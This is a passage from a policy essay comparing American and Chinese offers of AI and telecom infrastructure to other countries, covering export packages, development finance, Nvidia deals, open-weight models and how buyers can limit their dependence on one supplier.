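In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an export programme for American AI. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, models, cloud services and applications. According to Fedasiuk, the government promises them faster export licences and official help in arranging deals. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House described a National Champions Initiative, which would include foreign AI companies in the American packages, and a Tech Corps of volunteers to help poorer countries use AI in public services. The Treasury is offering finance through the World Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC).

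These measures address the weaknesses that helped Huawei win. They offer a loan, a complete system and people to install it. But Sharma wrote in September 2026 that the export programmes were still "closer to paper than practice". Their success will depend on whether a country with little money can get a working system on terms close to those China offers.

The United States had already tried competing on finance in Ethiopia. In 2021 a consortium led by the Kenyan operator Safaricom won a licence there for $850 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US International Development Finance Corporation had agreed to lend up to $500 million on condition that none of it was spent on Huawei or ZTE equipment. The offer came 15 years after ZTE's. Such a condition also covers only the loan itself, so a borrower can still buy Chinese equipment with the rest of its budget.

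Nvidia has moved faster than the government because it wants to sell chips. In October 2025 it announced that South Korea's government and several of its largest companies would deploy more than 260,000 of its processors. Projects like this give a country computers within its borders and let it choose which models to run. They also make its data centres dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software and, for most countries, on American export policy. Sharma sees Nvidia's bids as the closest American equivalent to China's early offers of telecom equipment, but concedes that they build dependence on Nvidia.

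American open-weight models would give customers more freedom. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports them, but Krejsa and colleagues found few details on how, and Sharma complains that American laboratories treat open models as a side project. The laboratories have a commercial reason to do so, since a customer who runs a free model may stop paying for a closed one. If the US government wants good open models, it may have to fund some of them.

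Creating an alternative AI model should be easier than creating a new maker of base stations. A new model doesn't have to work with another company's radios at thousands of sites, and once one customer can run it, millions of others can download it at almost no cost. But a phone network can use the same radios for ten years, while a model that leads its class today may look mediocre in a year. A single grant would buy an alternative that soon became obsolete, so the government would have to keep paying for new versions or find companies with their own reasons to release them. New chipmakers face obstacles more like those of Open RAN, because they need years of research, large orders and software that works as well as Nvidia's.

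### Independence or a different supplier

An American package can end a country's dependence on Huawei but leave it just as dependent on Nvidia and Microsoft. That may still be an improvement, because customers can challenge an American cut-off in American courts, and a country allied with the United States has less to fear from it than from China. A country that expects American sanctions might reasonably prefer Huawei. Washington's brief cap on foreign purchases of AI chips in 2025 gave even friendly governments a reason to want a second option.

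Krejsa and colleagues suggest that the United States should also support non-American alternatives, such as the open models of the French company Mistral, and give universities and companies abroad the tools to adapt models to their own languages. American firms would lose some sales, but the American offer would be more credible to governments that don't want to join either side. Krejsa and colleagues think countries are more likely to adopt AI systems they have helped to shape.

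Buyers can protect themselves most cheaply when they write the contract. They can buy chips, cloud services and models separately, keep the data they used to adapt a model, and make sure some of their own engineers can run it. Huawei's offer was attractive because one company would take care of everything, and each of these steps gives up part of that. Ethiopia needed such an offer in 2006 because it had few engineers who could have built the network without ZTE. A lender that wants a country to stay independent could pay for training and a trial of a second supplier, as well as the first supplier's equipment.
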